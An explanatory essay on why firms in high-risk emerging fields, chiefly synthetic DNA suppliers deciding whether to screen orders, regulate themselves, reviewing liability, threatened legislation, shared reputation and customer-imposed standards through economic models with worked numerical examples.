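# When firms in high-risk emerging technologies regulate themselves

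## What voluntary self-regulation is and why firms hesitate

Self-regulation means that firms set their own safety rules, alone or together, without a law requiring them to. It is common in chemicals, forestry and food, and in new fields it is often the only safety regulation there is.

Companies that make DNA to order receive a genetic sequence from a customer over the internet and send back the molecule by post. Before shipping it, they can choose to check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous virus or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that run these checks. The policy does not cover private buyers. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for the checks, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's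 *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and some of its rivals do not pay for them.

Screening DNA orders costs little. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. Comparing the ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones costs even less, since free tools exist. Orders that raise an alarm take more work, and RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 for each, a figure it treats as conservative. Yet *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. This leaves open why some firms decline a cheap precaution against a catastrophe and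 why so many others pay for it.

### The forms it takes

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) defines self-regulation more narrowly, as supplying a public good beyond what the law requires, so a code that changes nothing does not qualify. The broader definition includes a code whether or not it works, which leaves its effect open to investigation.

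The simplest form of voluntary self-regulation is a policy that one firm writes for itself and can drop at any time. A safety code is a written set of precautions that several firms agree to follow, usually through their trade association. These codes tend to be less strict than they sound. In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, Börkey and Lévêque (1998) drew on an inventory of 88 such commitments worldwide, half of them in the chemical industry, and found that the typical one set qualitative goals and did not provide for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

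Customers can also impose a standard on their suppliers. A supplier can legally refuse, but it loses the order, and some buyers are so large that no supplier can do without their business. Maurer argues in *The New Self-Governance* that almost all the increasingly effective private initiatives since the 1980s rest on this kind of leverage, with examples ranging from dolphin-safe tuna to artificial DNA.

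Among voluntary measures, the pledges that firms negotiate with a government are closest to law. Harrison explains in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the government expects firms to keep these pledges and often threatens regulation if they do not. A few of the pledges are binding contracts. Harrison distinguishes negotiated pledges from open challenges, which any firm may take up or ignore. The 33/50 program was one such challenge. The US Environmental Protection Agency called on companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic substances but did not require any participant to reach a particular level of performance.

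Real cases do not always fit just one of these categories. IFP spoke to a German DNA supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American federal research grants. The supplier was responding to its customers, who were following a US government rule that did not legally bind the supplier itself.

### Where the incentive goes missing

RAND estimates that every euro spent on mandatory screening across the European Union would avoid about six euros of losses. Suppliers and laboratories would pay for the screening, but nearly all of the benefit would go to people who would otherwise have fallen ill or lost income, most of whom have never bought DNA. Economists call this an externality: a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A firm that prevents the harm therefore does not collect the benefit. The estimate is only a rough guide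 because it depends on assumptions about events that have never happened, but firms would face the same incentive problem if the savings were two euros or twenty.

A firm that acts alone gets less safety for its money than this average suggests, because a malicious buyer it turns away can try another supplier. That is one reason RAND's estimate of the yearly net benefit rises with coverage, from €193 million under voluntary guidance to €4.6 billion under a mandate. The careful firm also charges more or delivers later than rivals that skip the work. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes the result as "market conditions that favor companies" without that modest cost.

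Liability, a firm's legal duty to pay for harm it causes, could in principle give DNA suppliers a financial reason to screen. Under full liability, a supplier expects to pay the whole cost of the harm, so it would screen whenever screening cost less than the damage it could expect to prevent. But investigators would find it hard to trace misused DNA to its maker unless makers kept good records, as IFP notes. A firm also can't pay out more than it owns. COVID-19 cost the American economy trillions of dollars, and a start-up with a few million in the bank could cover almost none of a loss on that scale. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, and it ignores the part of the harm it could never pay for when deciding whether to screen.

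Reputation restores some of the missing incentive, but firms that outsiders cannot tell apart share a reputation, and one firm's accident can damage it for all of them. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too, according to analysts whom Lenox cites. Danger alone does not produce this effect. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, contrasts chemicals with pharmaceuticals. A 1998 study put deaths from drug side effects in the United States at more than 100,000 a year, yet the public thought much better of drug makers than of chemical companies. She attributes this to patients feeling the benefit of a medicine directly, whereas chemical companies sell mostly to other companies, and the public knows them as a group and chiefly by their accidents. DNA suppliers also sell to other organisations. Industry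 representatives told Hovde and colleagues that even a near-miss, with no actual attack, could hurt the whole trade if the public blamed DNA suppliers for it.

Every firm benefits from its industry's good name, including those that do nothing to earn it. Firms can therefore free ride, benefiting from others' precautions without taking their own, and the firms that do take precautions have few ways to stop free riders. Lenox notes that antitrust law forbids competitors to boycott a rival together and makes fines legally risky, so a code can punish only firms that agree to the punishment, and those that don't agree can leave. Yet a means of punishing members directly is the foremost condition of an effective programme, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Without entry checks or penalties, a code may also suffer from adverse selection,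 attracting poor performers who want its good name. Lenox and a co-author found this pattern in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

Another motive is regulatory threat, the chance that a government will impose binding rules if firms do not act. This threat seems to matter a lot to managers. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. But if a code prevents a law, every firm avoids that law, including free riders.

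Unlike a regulatory threat, backlash comes after a disaster. It takes the form of excessive regulation or public rejection, and it hurts careful and careless firms alike. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a theoretical paper on products with both civilian and military uses, finds that fear of backlash never adequately replaces full liability and can make matters worse.

Firms also hesitate because they do not know how much self-regulation is enough. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA suppliers and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said that the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about how much to do. Suppliers did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors. A firm in that position might be willing to match an industry standard but not to guess what it should be.

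Size partly explains why so many firms regulate themselves anyway. Nash argues that a company with a large market share also bears a large share of any damage to the industry's reputation, and can spread the fixed cost of writing a code over more sales. This is consistent with the claim in GEN's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (June 2026) that many of the largest DNA suppliers screen voluntarily because they see a role for themselves in maintaining public trust. The letter's signatories nonetheless ask for a legal mandate. Some suppliers also screen to keep customers who hold federal grants, so the share of orders that suppliers screen, 80%, is not a measure of goodwill.

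### What changes in a new and dangerous field

Older industries face all of these pressures too. Emerging high-risk fields differ first in that their harms are rare and very large. A chemical plant releases pollutants every day, and a manager or a neighbour can see whether the amount goes up or down. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so suppliers infer that the risk is small. IFP accepts that this inference was valid in the past but argues that advances in AI and biology are undermining it. With no accidents to count, insurers have little basis for setting premiums, and suppliers have little basis for deciding how much to spend on safety.

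In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014), Maurer says one advantage of private standards is that industry usually knows much more than government about how to design solutions. But he adds that suppliers who share what they know may find their customers demanding still higher standards, so they have a reason to keep quiet unless they get a say in the resulting standards.

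These technologies also change quickly. In 2002 synthesising the poliovirus genome cost $300,000; the same material now costs less than $1,000, by IFP's account, and roughly 200 companies sell DNA of gene length. About four firms control much of the bulk market, and dozens of smaller ones serve specialised niches. A newcomer has no name to protect and few assets to lose in court, so concerns about reputation and liability restrain it less. It may also have had no part in writing any code the older firms agreed on.

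### Four questions, and the evidence that bears on them

People who ask whether self-regulation "works" may be asking whether a code is created, which firms join it, whether members comply with it, or whether harm falls. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck 2009) separates the reasons for taking part from the effects on the environment. Separating all four questions is useful because a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another.

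Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, Nash found only about seven with codes of environmental practice. About a third of the companies in the American textile association adopted its code, and they tended to be suppliers to brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own. A large membership can even be a sign of a weak code, since firms may join because it requires little of them. Nash ranks codes by how much members must show to demonstrate compliance, from only a declaration of commitment, through policies, targets and audits, to published results. Even an audit may establish only that a firm has a plan for accidents, not whether the plan is any good. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which drew on a set of case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes is often questionable.

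Economic models bear mostly on the first two questions. Economists assume what firms want and know, then work out what those firms would do. Such models are useful because they can isolate a single cause and overturn a plausible guess, such as the guess that fear of backlash makes up for weak liability. But a model cannot show whether real firms resemble the ones in it. The same caution applies to cost–benefit models of rare disasters, whose results depend on assumptions about how well screening works and how many firms comply.

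Statistical studies compare many firms, typically members of a programme with non-members. They are the best evidence on who joins, and they can provide some evidence on compliance and harm. But firms choose whether to join, and Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih observe that this choice may be correlated with the outcomes under study. If the firms that join were going to clean up anyway, the programme looks more effective than it is. Harrison notes that a programme can also look less effective than it is, when the firms that join would have done less than the rest without it. She thinks overestimation is more likely where the programme pays no subsidy.

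A programme's measured effect also depends on the baseline. It is easier to report a fall in pollution since some starting year than to estimate what would have happened without the programme, and harder still to compare the programme with the law that might have taken its place. Often the data do not exist. Of 137 voluntary agreements in a European Commission study that Harrison cites, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results. Measuring effects by outcomes nearly fails for catastrophes, because careful and careless firms alike have had none.

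Histories follow a few cases closely, so they can show whether an accident, a bill or a code came first, and sometimes what reasons managers gave one another. Their weakness is that a few cases differ in many ways at once. Börkey and Lévêque observe that Responsible Care took a strict form in Canada, where accidents and the threat of new law preceded it, and a loose form in France, where there had been neither. They take this as a sign that outside pressure matters a great deal, and they may well be right. But a Canadian court could also hold a breach of the code against a company, which a French court would not do, and two countries are too few to separate the effect of the courts from that of the pressure.

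## Models of liability, threatened laws and shared reputation

Economists who model self-regulation usually start with a firm that cares only about profit and look for conditions under which it would still pay for safety. Liability, the threat of a new law, and a reputation shared with competitors can each give it a reason to do so. The models are most useful for showing when these incentives stop being enough, which in high-risk fields is often sooner than one would expect.

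### Liability

In the standard model of accidents, a firm decides how much to spend on care. Call that amount x, the chance of an accident p(x), and the harm an accident would do h. More care lowers the chance, though each further euro lowers it by less. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes picks the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h,

which is the cost of precaution plus expected damages. It goes on spending until one more euro of care saves only one euro of damages. Because h includes everybody's losses, the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also cheapest for society.

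Now suppose the firm has assets A, and investigators have only a chance t of tracing the harm to it. The firm then minimises

x + p(x) × t × (the smaller of h and A).

The table gives invented figures, in millions of euros, for an accident that would cause €1,000 million of harm. The last three columns show the firm's spending on care plus the damages it expects to pay, assuming investigators always trace the harm to the firm.

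| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Firm that can pay in full | Firm with assets of 300 | Firm with assets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 5% | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| 30 | 2% | 50 | 36 | 32 |

In this model, a firm spends less on care when it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. The firm that can pay in full spends 30, the firm with assets of 300 spends 10 and runs more than twice the risk, and the firm with assets of 100 spends nothing. Shavell (1986) analysed this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* and counted liability insurance as part of what a firm can pay.

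Poor tracing can reduce spending on care just as limited assets can. A rich firm that investigators would catch only 30% of the time faces the same costs as those in the column for assets of 300, so it also spends 10. A firm with both weaknesses, assets of 300 and a 30% chance of being caught, expects to pay at most 90 after an accident (30% of 300), and it spends nothing on care.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape liability from injurers who cannot pay, two problems that economists long treated as one. A firm that is hard to trace discounts every harm by the same fraction, whatever its size. A firm with few assets still pays in full for small harms, so a DNA start-up with €5 million in the bank has good reason to prevent a laboratory fire that would cost €1 million. But an outbreak costing €50 million and one costing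 €50 billion would both bankrupt it, so liability gives it no reason to work harder to prevent the larger one.

The remedies also differ. If investigators catch three in ten culprits, a court can restore the full incentive to take care by setting damages at three and a third times the harm. But higher damages add no incentive for a firm that could not have paid the original sum.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays whenever it causes harm, and Shavell found that it takes too little care as soon as its assets fall short of the harm. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court requires, and its care falls short only at some lower level of assets. The reason is that a little extra spending on care can wipe out the whole bill. In the example, a court that required spending of 30 would get it from any firm with assets above 400.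 Strict liability would get it only from firms with more than about 667. (The threshold is below 1,000 because the example allows only three levels of care.)

Courts judge negligence against a standard of due care, which they may not have in a new field. A safety code can supply one. Lenox notes that a firm may be able to cite a standard set of practices as evidence of due diligence, so a firm worried about lawsuits has a reason to join a code even if it expects no change in its reputation.

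Weak liability also leads firms to take up activities whose expected harm exceeds their benefits. Shavell (2005) models individuals but expects the results to carry over largely to firms. In the model, people with enough assets take up a risky activity only when its benefits exceed the harm they expect to cause, while those with too few assets take it up too often. The firm in the table with assets of 100 expects to pay 10 in damages for 100 of expected harm, so it will enter any market that offers a profit above 10.

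A government can try to close the gap by requiring firms to hold a minimum of assets or buy liability insurance before they start. An asset requirement large enough to cover a catastrophe would exclude nearly every firm, including those whose work is worth the risk. Insurance is more practical where the insurer can inspect a firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. If the insurer cannot inspect these precautions, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful.

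### The threat of a law

A firm that has little to fear from the courts may still worry about new laws. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon remarks that a sudden rise in voluntary environmental protection looks strange, even suspicious, to anyone used to companies that lobby the state to raise their rivals' costs. Voluntary protection raises a firm's own costs, so the firm's reasons for choosing it need explaining.

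A firm may regulate itself to keep a stricter law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game between polluting firms and the consumers who buy their products and breathe their pollution.

In the first stage, identical firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, if any. The choice is binding, as when a firm builds a cleaner process into its plant or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest.

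In the second stage, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. Entering has a fixed cost, because consumers must find out how the pollution affects them and which remedies would work, and agree on a strategy. Firms are fewer and know their own costs, so the model sets their organising cost at zero. If consumers stay out, no law follows. If they organise, both sides lobby, and their spending determines how much further the law makes the firms cut pollution. Each extra dollar of lobbying achieves less than the last.

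In the third stage, the firms produce and sell. Their costs depend on the total cut, voluntary and mandatory together.

Maxwell and colleagues solve the game backwards. Let V be the voluntary cut, M the further cut that a law would impose, and U the value consumers place on a given total. Consumers stay out if

U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − lobbying cost − organising cost.

The firms look for the smallest V that satisfies this condition. They adopt it if it costs them less than doing nothing and fighting the law.

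Suppose consumers value each unit of pollution control at 10 and organising costs them 25. If the firms do nothing, consumers organise, spend another 15 on lobbying and win a law that cuts pollution by 10 units. Their net gain is 100 − 40 = 60.

A voluntary cut of 6 units would not stop consumers from fighting, even though it is also worth 60 to them, because they could still fight for more and would start from a better position. Suppose that after a voluntary cut of 8 units they would spend only 5 on lobbying and end up with 11 units in all. Fighting would then be worth 110 − 30 = 80, the same as accepting the 8 units without a fight, so the firms must cut 8 units to prevent one.

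Firms over-invest in this sense. The voluntary cut raises the value of political entry from 60 to 80, but it raises the value of staying out by more, from 0 to 80. By contrast, a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market usually tries to make entry less profitable.

In this example, pollution falls by 8 units instead of 10, but neither side has to pay for lobbying, and that saving is large enough to leave both better off. Consumers end up with 80 instead of 60. If each unit of pollution reduction costs the firms 6 and they would have spent 15 on lobbying, they pay 48 instead of 75.

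In the general proof, consumers can always choose to fight, and voluntary cuts make fighting more valuable to them than it was when firms had done nothing. If they stay out anyway, they must be at least as well off as they would be if they fought. The proof requires that one side's lobbying not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. Otherwise a voluntary cut could weaken the consumers' position in a fight, and firms could then persuade them to stay out with cuts worth less to consumers than the original law.

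More public pressure does not always produce more self-regulation in this model. When organising is very expensive, consumers pose no threat and firms do nothing. As the cost falls, firms make larger voluntary cuts. If it falls far enough, cuts large enough to keep consumers from organising may cost firms more than fighting them, and the voluntary cuts can stop abruptly. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government funding for consumer groups can backfire. Their own test, on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, supports the basic claim that firms restrain themselves when threatened.

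When few people have heard of a technology, the public probably does not know what to ask for and finds it hard to organise. The model then predicts little self-regulation until an accident or a campaign makes organising easier.

The firms also have to act together. At the level of restraint that is best for the group, each firm would rather skip its own cuts and benefit from the milder law that the others' cuts secure. If consumers demand a small enough cut, each firm will make its share even without coordination to avoid a fight over the law. But firms that cannot coordinate prevent fewer laws. Maxwell and colleagues therefore argue that antitrust authorities should let competitors agree on pollution limits, even though they would prosecute the same firms for agreeing on prices.

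### Does the code block a better law?

Brent Blackwelder, as president of Friends of the Earth, complained that companies had "specifically designed" some environmental changes to prevent stricter public policies. In the example above, his complaint would have some merit, because the law would have cut 10 units and the firms cut 8.

Maxwell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They show that even the political fight produces less pollution control than would be best for society, because consumers are numerous and each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Self-regulation can be even further from the best level. When they say both sides gain, they are comparing a voluntary cut with an expensive political contest, not with the law that a well-informed and public-spirited government would write.

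The result also relies on assumptions that suit a chemical plant better than a new technology. Firms in the model cannot reverse their voluntary measures, whereas a real company can drop a safety policy once legislators have moved on. Consumers in the model also know how much harm they face. When firms understand a hazard much better than the public does, people may accept weaker measures than they would if they knew the facts.

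Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) formalize the objection in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*. In their model, a law is more likely to pass the harder a regulator works to gather evidence and persuade legislators. The more a firm has already done to regulate itself, the less a law would add, and the less reason the regulator has to work for one.

Suppose the ideal law is worth 100 to the public, and securing a chance p of passing it costs the regulator 100p². If the firm does nothing, her best choice is a 50% chance, which costs 25 and leaves an expected gain of 25. If the firm takes voluntary measures worth 40, the law would add only 60, so her best choice falls to a 30% chance, which costs 9. The threat of legislation is weaker, but the expected gain rises to 49, which is 30 from the possible law plus 28 from the voluntary measures if the law fails, minus the cost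 of 9. Fleckinger and Glachant find that self-regulation always makes the public better off when legislation is the regulator's only tool.

The conclusion reverses if the regulator would have negotiated an agreement with the firm before going to the legislature. The terms the firm will accept depend on what it fears will happen if the talks fail. Voluntary measures weaken the threat of a law, so the regulator can extract less. A firm that looks ahead takes such measures only if they lower the target it will later have to accept, so the public loses whenever the firm takes them. The firm does so only when the regulator is a strong bargainer, since a weak one will agree to a low target anyway.

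These results depend on the models' assumptions. If the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than whether it passes, self-regulation leaves welfare unchanged. Fleckinger and Glachant also cite an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell in which self-regulation is beneficial. In that model, the regulator tries for a tax first and offers a subsidised agreement only if the tax fails. The objection is therefore strongest where a government was ready to negotiate something firmer. Where the only alternative was a law that might not pass, a voluntary code may still be worth having even if it makes the law less likely.

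### Ten firms under one threat

In these models, a voluntary agreement is a bargain in which firms meet a target and the regulator refrains from legislating. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, begin with a single firm that knows the probability of legislation. If a law would cost the firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm should accept any agreement that costs it less than 30. The regulator wants at least as much pollution control as she would expect from trying to legislate. Some agreement always suits both, because an agreement can let the firm choose the cheapest method and spares both sides other costs of legislation.

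Segerson and Miceli find that a firm generally accepts a stricter agreement when the threatened law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can even be as strict as is best for society, but this is not guaranteed. When several firms are involved, free riding can make an agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examined whether free riding destroys a voluntary agreement altogether. They start with two identical firms that each emit 10 units and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms do not do this voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and keep $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each earns $96. If only one acts, it has to cut to 6 to meet the target and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100.

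If its rival has promised to act, a firm will refuse, because it earns $100 by refusing and $96 by acting. If its rival has refused, the firm will act, because it earns $84 by acting and $64 by refusing. One firm therefore makes all the cuts needed to meet the industry's target. This costs more than splitting the cuts equally, because deeper cuts are more expensive, and total profit before tax is $184 instead of $192. Both firms still prefer this outcome to the tax.

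Dawson and Segerson prove that, with more firms, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. In their model, the tax is certain to follow if the firms miss the target, but an uncertain law like the one in Segerson and Miceli can replace it.

Suppose ten firms each face a 30% chance of a law that would cost each of them 100, so each expects to lose 30. A safety code would remove the threat at a total cost of 200, split equally among the firms that join.

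With all ten firms in the code, each pays 20, which is less than the 30 it expects to lose from the law. But any firm can see that the other nine would keep the code going without it, at 22.2 each, so it leaves and pays nothing. A second and a third firm leave for the same reason, and the remaining seven pay 28.6 each. If one more left, the other six would have to pay 33.3 each, which is more than they expect to lose from the law, so they would abandon the code. The firm that left would save 28.6 but face the threatened law again, with an expected loss of 30. It therefore stays, and the code survives with seven members and three free riders.

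Changing the probability of the law, with everything else the same, gives a result that is easy to get backwards.

| Chance of the law | Expected loss per firm | Members of the code | Each member pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | none | – |
| 22% | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 30 | 7 | 28.6 |
| 45% | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 4 | 50 |

Below 20% no code can form, because even a tenth of the bill exceeds the expected loss. Just above 20% every firm has to join. As the threat grows beyond that, membership *falls*, since fewer firms are willing to carry the whole cost and the rest notice. Low membership is therefore poor evidence that firms do not take a threat seriously. (If the regulator uses the stronger threat to demand a more expensive code, membership need not fall.)

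The arrangement is fragile, however. Each of the seven members gains only 1.4 by staying. If one member's manager thinks the chance of a law is 25% instead of 30%, that firm will leave and the code will fail, even if the other six have judged the threat correctly. The example also doesn't determine which three firms free-ride, and every firm would like to be one of them.

Self-regulation may also never start. No firm will pay 200 alone to avoid an expected loss of 30, so it is also an equilibrium for all ten firms to wait for each other. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to reach the better outcome because no firm does worse there and some do better. That seems reasonable for an industry with a functioning trade association, but less so for a new industry whose firms barely know each other.

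Someone also has to check that members keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, observe that earlier theory had largely ignored the cost of doing so. If inspections add 30 to the total cost, seven members would have to pay 32.9 each, which is too much, so the code needs an eighth member.

A more serious difficulty is that firms may be unable to compensate for free riders when the risk is catastrophic. Seven chemical companies can make up for three polluters by cutting their own pollution further, which keeps the total entering the river the same. But however carefully seven DNA suppliers screen their orders, a malicious buyer can still go to one of the three that don't. A code with free riders may therefore satisfy a legislature and still leave most of the danger in place.

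If the regulator insisted that all ten firms join, each would pay 20 and none could leave without bringing back the threat, so in the model free riding disappears. But every firm would also gain a veto. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000), a regulator negotiates with several firms, and the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome.

### Shared reputation

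An industry's reputation gives its members a common interest without help from a legislature. The strength of that interest depends on what outsiders can see. Lenox argues that if outsiders can judge and compare companies' records, they will reward careful firms and punish careless ones, and no code is necessary. If they cannot, their reactions are close to arbitrary, and activists may target a company simply because it is large and well known.

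A careful firm in that position might publish its own safety record. But the figures mean little when no rival has published any, and they may give critics something to attack. So the firm turns to its trade association.

Suppose an accident at any one of ten equal firms would cost each of them €50 million in lost business. A precaution costing €20 million would lower a firm's own chance of an accident by ten percentage points. If all ten take it, each pays €20 million and avoids an expected loss of €50 million, so the industry has good reason to write a code. But each firm's precaution reduces its own expected loss by only €5 million and the other nine firms' by €45 million in total, so a firm saves €15 million by skipping the precaution, whatever the others do.

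This is a harder problem than the threatened law, where seven firms kept paying because the code would collapse if one of them left. Here, one firm's shirking causes no collapse and only slightly raises the risk for everyone.

It helps if firms differ in size, because a large firm may bear enough of the loss to justify the precaution on its own. The accident costs the industry €500 million, so a firm that bears at least 40% of this recovers the €20 million it spends on the precaution and will take it whatever its competitors do. It has no similar reason to stay quiet about its competitors' precautions.

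If outsiders *can* tell firms apart, a good name may be worth protecting even for a small company. Carl Shapiro worked out when, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). In his model buyers discover the quality of a product only after they have paid for it. A firm can keep its promise of high quality, or it can sell the cheapest version at the high-quality price once and lose its customers. Keeping the promise pays if

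yearly premium ≥ interest rate × saving from cheating,

where the premium is the price minus the cost of making the product properly. If cheating saves 100 and the interest rate is 10%, the premium has to be at least 10 a year. A firm that cheats gains 100 now and gives up 10 a year for ever, which at that interest rate is also worth 100.

A new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers trust it. The premium it then charges makes up for that early loss, so reputable firms do not earn unusually high profits.

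Shapiro's condition is easy to meet when customers find out quickly, but harder to meet for safety, because customers may never discover a skipped precaution. If they have only a chance q of discovering the cheating in any year, the required premium is the interest rate times the saving, divided by q. At a 10% interest rate and a 1% chance of discovery, a firm that could save 100 a year by skipping a precaution needs a premium of 1,000 a year to stay honest, ten times the saving. An inspector who raised the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the required premium to 20. When accidents are rare, a reputation for safety therefore depends much more on inspection than on the accidents themselves.

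Buyers must also care whether a supplier is careful. In Shapiro's model, customers pay a premium because they get a better product. But a laboratory that orders DNA from a careful supplier receives the same molecule it could have bought elsewhere. Unless the laboratory has its own reason to prefer careful suppliers, the supplier earns no premium that it could lose by becoming careless.

A shared reputation weakens the incentive to be honest even further. Suppose buyers can detect the average quality of ten firms but not the quality of any one. When one firm cheats, the average falls by a tenth, and so does every firm's premium. The cheating firm keeps its customers and saves 100 every year, while losing only that tenth of its premium. At the same interest rate, honesty now pays only if the premium is at least 1,100 a year, compared with 10 for a firm that buyers can identify and catch at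 once.

A code can help careful firms by giving them a reputation separate from the rest of the industry's. But its members then share that reputation, and Lenox points out that a firm already enjoying the benefits of membership has a reason to spend less on the precautions it promised. This is the same temptation that firms face across the industry, but members of a code can at least agree to be inspected.

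## Models of large customers who impose standards on suppliers

A large customer can take its orders elsewhere if a supplier fails an inspection, whereas a trade association can inspect its members but rarely punish them. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a 2012 working paper by Sebastian von Engelhardt and Stephen Maurer, models when customers would use that power to demand safety from their suppliers, and how much safety they would demand. Von Engelhardt and Maurer call it the first formal model of customers who enforce private standards in this way.

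The paper is an unfinished draft. Of its seven propositions, two have no proof, one has only a verbal argument, and one rests on a graph. No journal seems to have published a finished version, and Maurer (2017), in *Self-Governance in Science*, still cites the 2012 working paper. The model is still worth examining because most of its results are easy to check with simple numbers, and one needs a correction.

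### Customers who want the cheapest input

The suppliers in the model sell a dual-use input (one with both civilian and military uses), such as synthetic DNA. The customers are companies, such as drug makers, that buy the input for research and sell the resulting products in markets with few competitors.

First, the customers choose a level of precaution, r, that every supplier must follow. For example, r might be how thoroughly a supplier checks each order. Then suppliers and customers trade, and prices settle. A higher r makes each unit of the input more expensive to produce and lowers the chance of a disaster, though each further increase lowers it by less.

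A disaster hurts firms in two ways. Courts make the supplier pay for some or all of the harm. There may also be a backlash that shuts the technology down, in which case the customers lose the profits they expected from it. A customer's expected profit is therefore

τ(r) × [σ × η × W − R].

Here τ(r) is the chance that no backlash shuts the industry down, and σ is the chance that the customer's research succeeds. W is the value of the resulting product to everyone, including its buyers, and η is the share of W that the customer keeps as profit. R is the cost of the research, which depends on the input price, p.

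If there is no risk of backlash, τ equals 1, and r matters to the customer only through the price. The customer picks the r at which

∂p/∂r = 0,

which is where the price is lowest. Competition keeps that price down to the suppliers' costs, and those costs include the damages they expect to pay. Under full liability the price therefore reflects all the harm a disaster would do, even to strangers, and the cheapest input for the customer is also the cheapest for society. This gives the first proposition: with full liability and no backlash, customers choose exactly the level of precaution that is best for society. They need no public spirit to do it.

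Suppose there are four suppliers and each sells 5 units. (The full model lets output vary.) Producing x units costs ½x²r, which comes to 12.5r for each supplier. The chance of a disaster is 1/(1 + r), and a disaster leads to damages of 800. A terrorist is equally likely to order from any of the four, so each supplier expects to pay a quarter of the damages. Its total cost is

12.5r + 200/(1 + r).

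Raising r is worthwhile until a little more precaution costs as much as it saves, which happens when 200/(1 + r)² = 12.5, or r = 3. If the courts can recover only 200 of the 800, perhaps because the suppliers are judgment-proof, the second term falls to 50/(1 + r) and the r with the lowest cost is 1.

| Level of precaution, r | Chance of disaster | Cost of precautions | Supplier's total cost if courts recover 800 | Supplier's total cost if courts recover 200 |
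|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 25 | 91.7 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 37.5 | 87.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

Weak liability thus doubles the chance of a disaster, from one in four to one in two. Together the four suppliers save 100 on precautions, while the expected harm rises by 200. The second proposition generalizes this result, stating that customers choose too little precaution when liability is incomplete and there is no backlash. The draft omits the proof, but the example makes the reason clear. The input is cheap partly because its price leaves out most of the risk, and a customer looking for the lowest price has no reason to account for that risk.

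### What the fear of backlash adds

If a disaster would also end the use of the technology, customers have a reason of their own to prevent one. They raise r until

dτ/dr × [σηW − R] = τ × ∂R/∂p × ∂p/∂r.

The left side is the increase in the industry's chance of survival, multiplied by the profit the customer would lose if the industry failed. The right side is the extra cost of doing research with a more expensive input.

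Patients also lose when a technology disappears, because the medicines it would have produced would have been worth more to them than the price. When each product has a single seller, a planner who cared about everyone would replace the customer's share, ηW, with the whole value, W, in the equation. The left side would be larger, so the planner would choose a higher r. So, by the third proposition, customers who face a risk of backlash choose too little precaution even under full liability, unless they keep all the value their products create.

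Market power narrows this gap. A company with weak competitors keeps more of the value of its products, so it has more to lose from a backlash. In the extreme case, a monopolist that charged every buyer the most they would pay would keep all of that value and choose the best level of precaution. Concentrated industries may therefore be better at demanding safety from their suppliers. This is a weak argument for monopoly, however, because buyers in the extreme case would gain nothing from the products.

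The fourth proposition combines backlash with incomplete liability. Von Engelhardt and Maurer argue that the fear of backlash increases the shortfall left by weak courts, because the backlash is itself a harm and customers bear only part of it. Some scholars have suggested instead that this fear can make up for weak courts.

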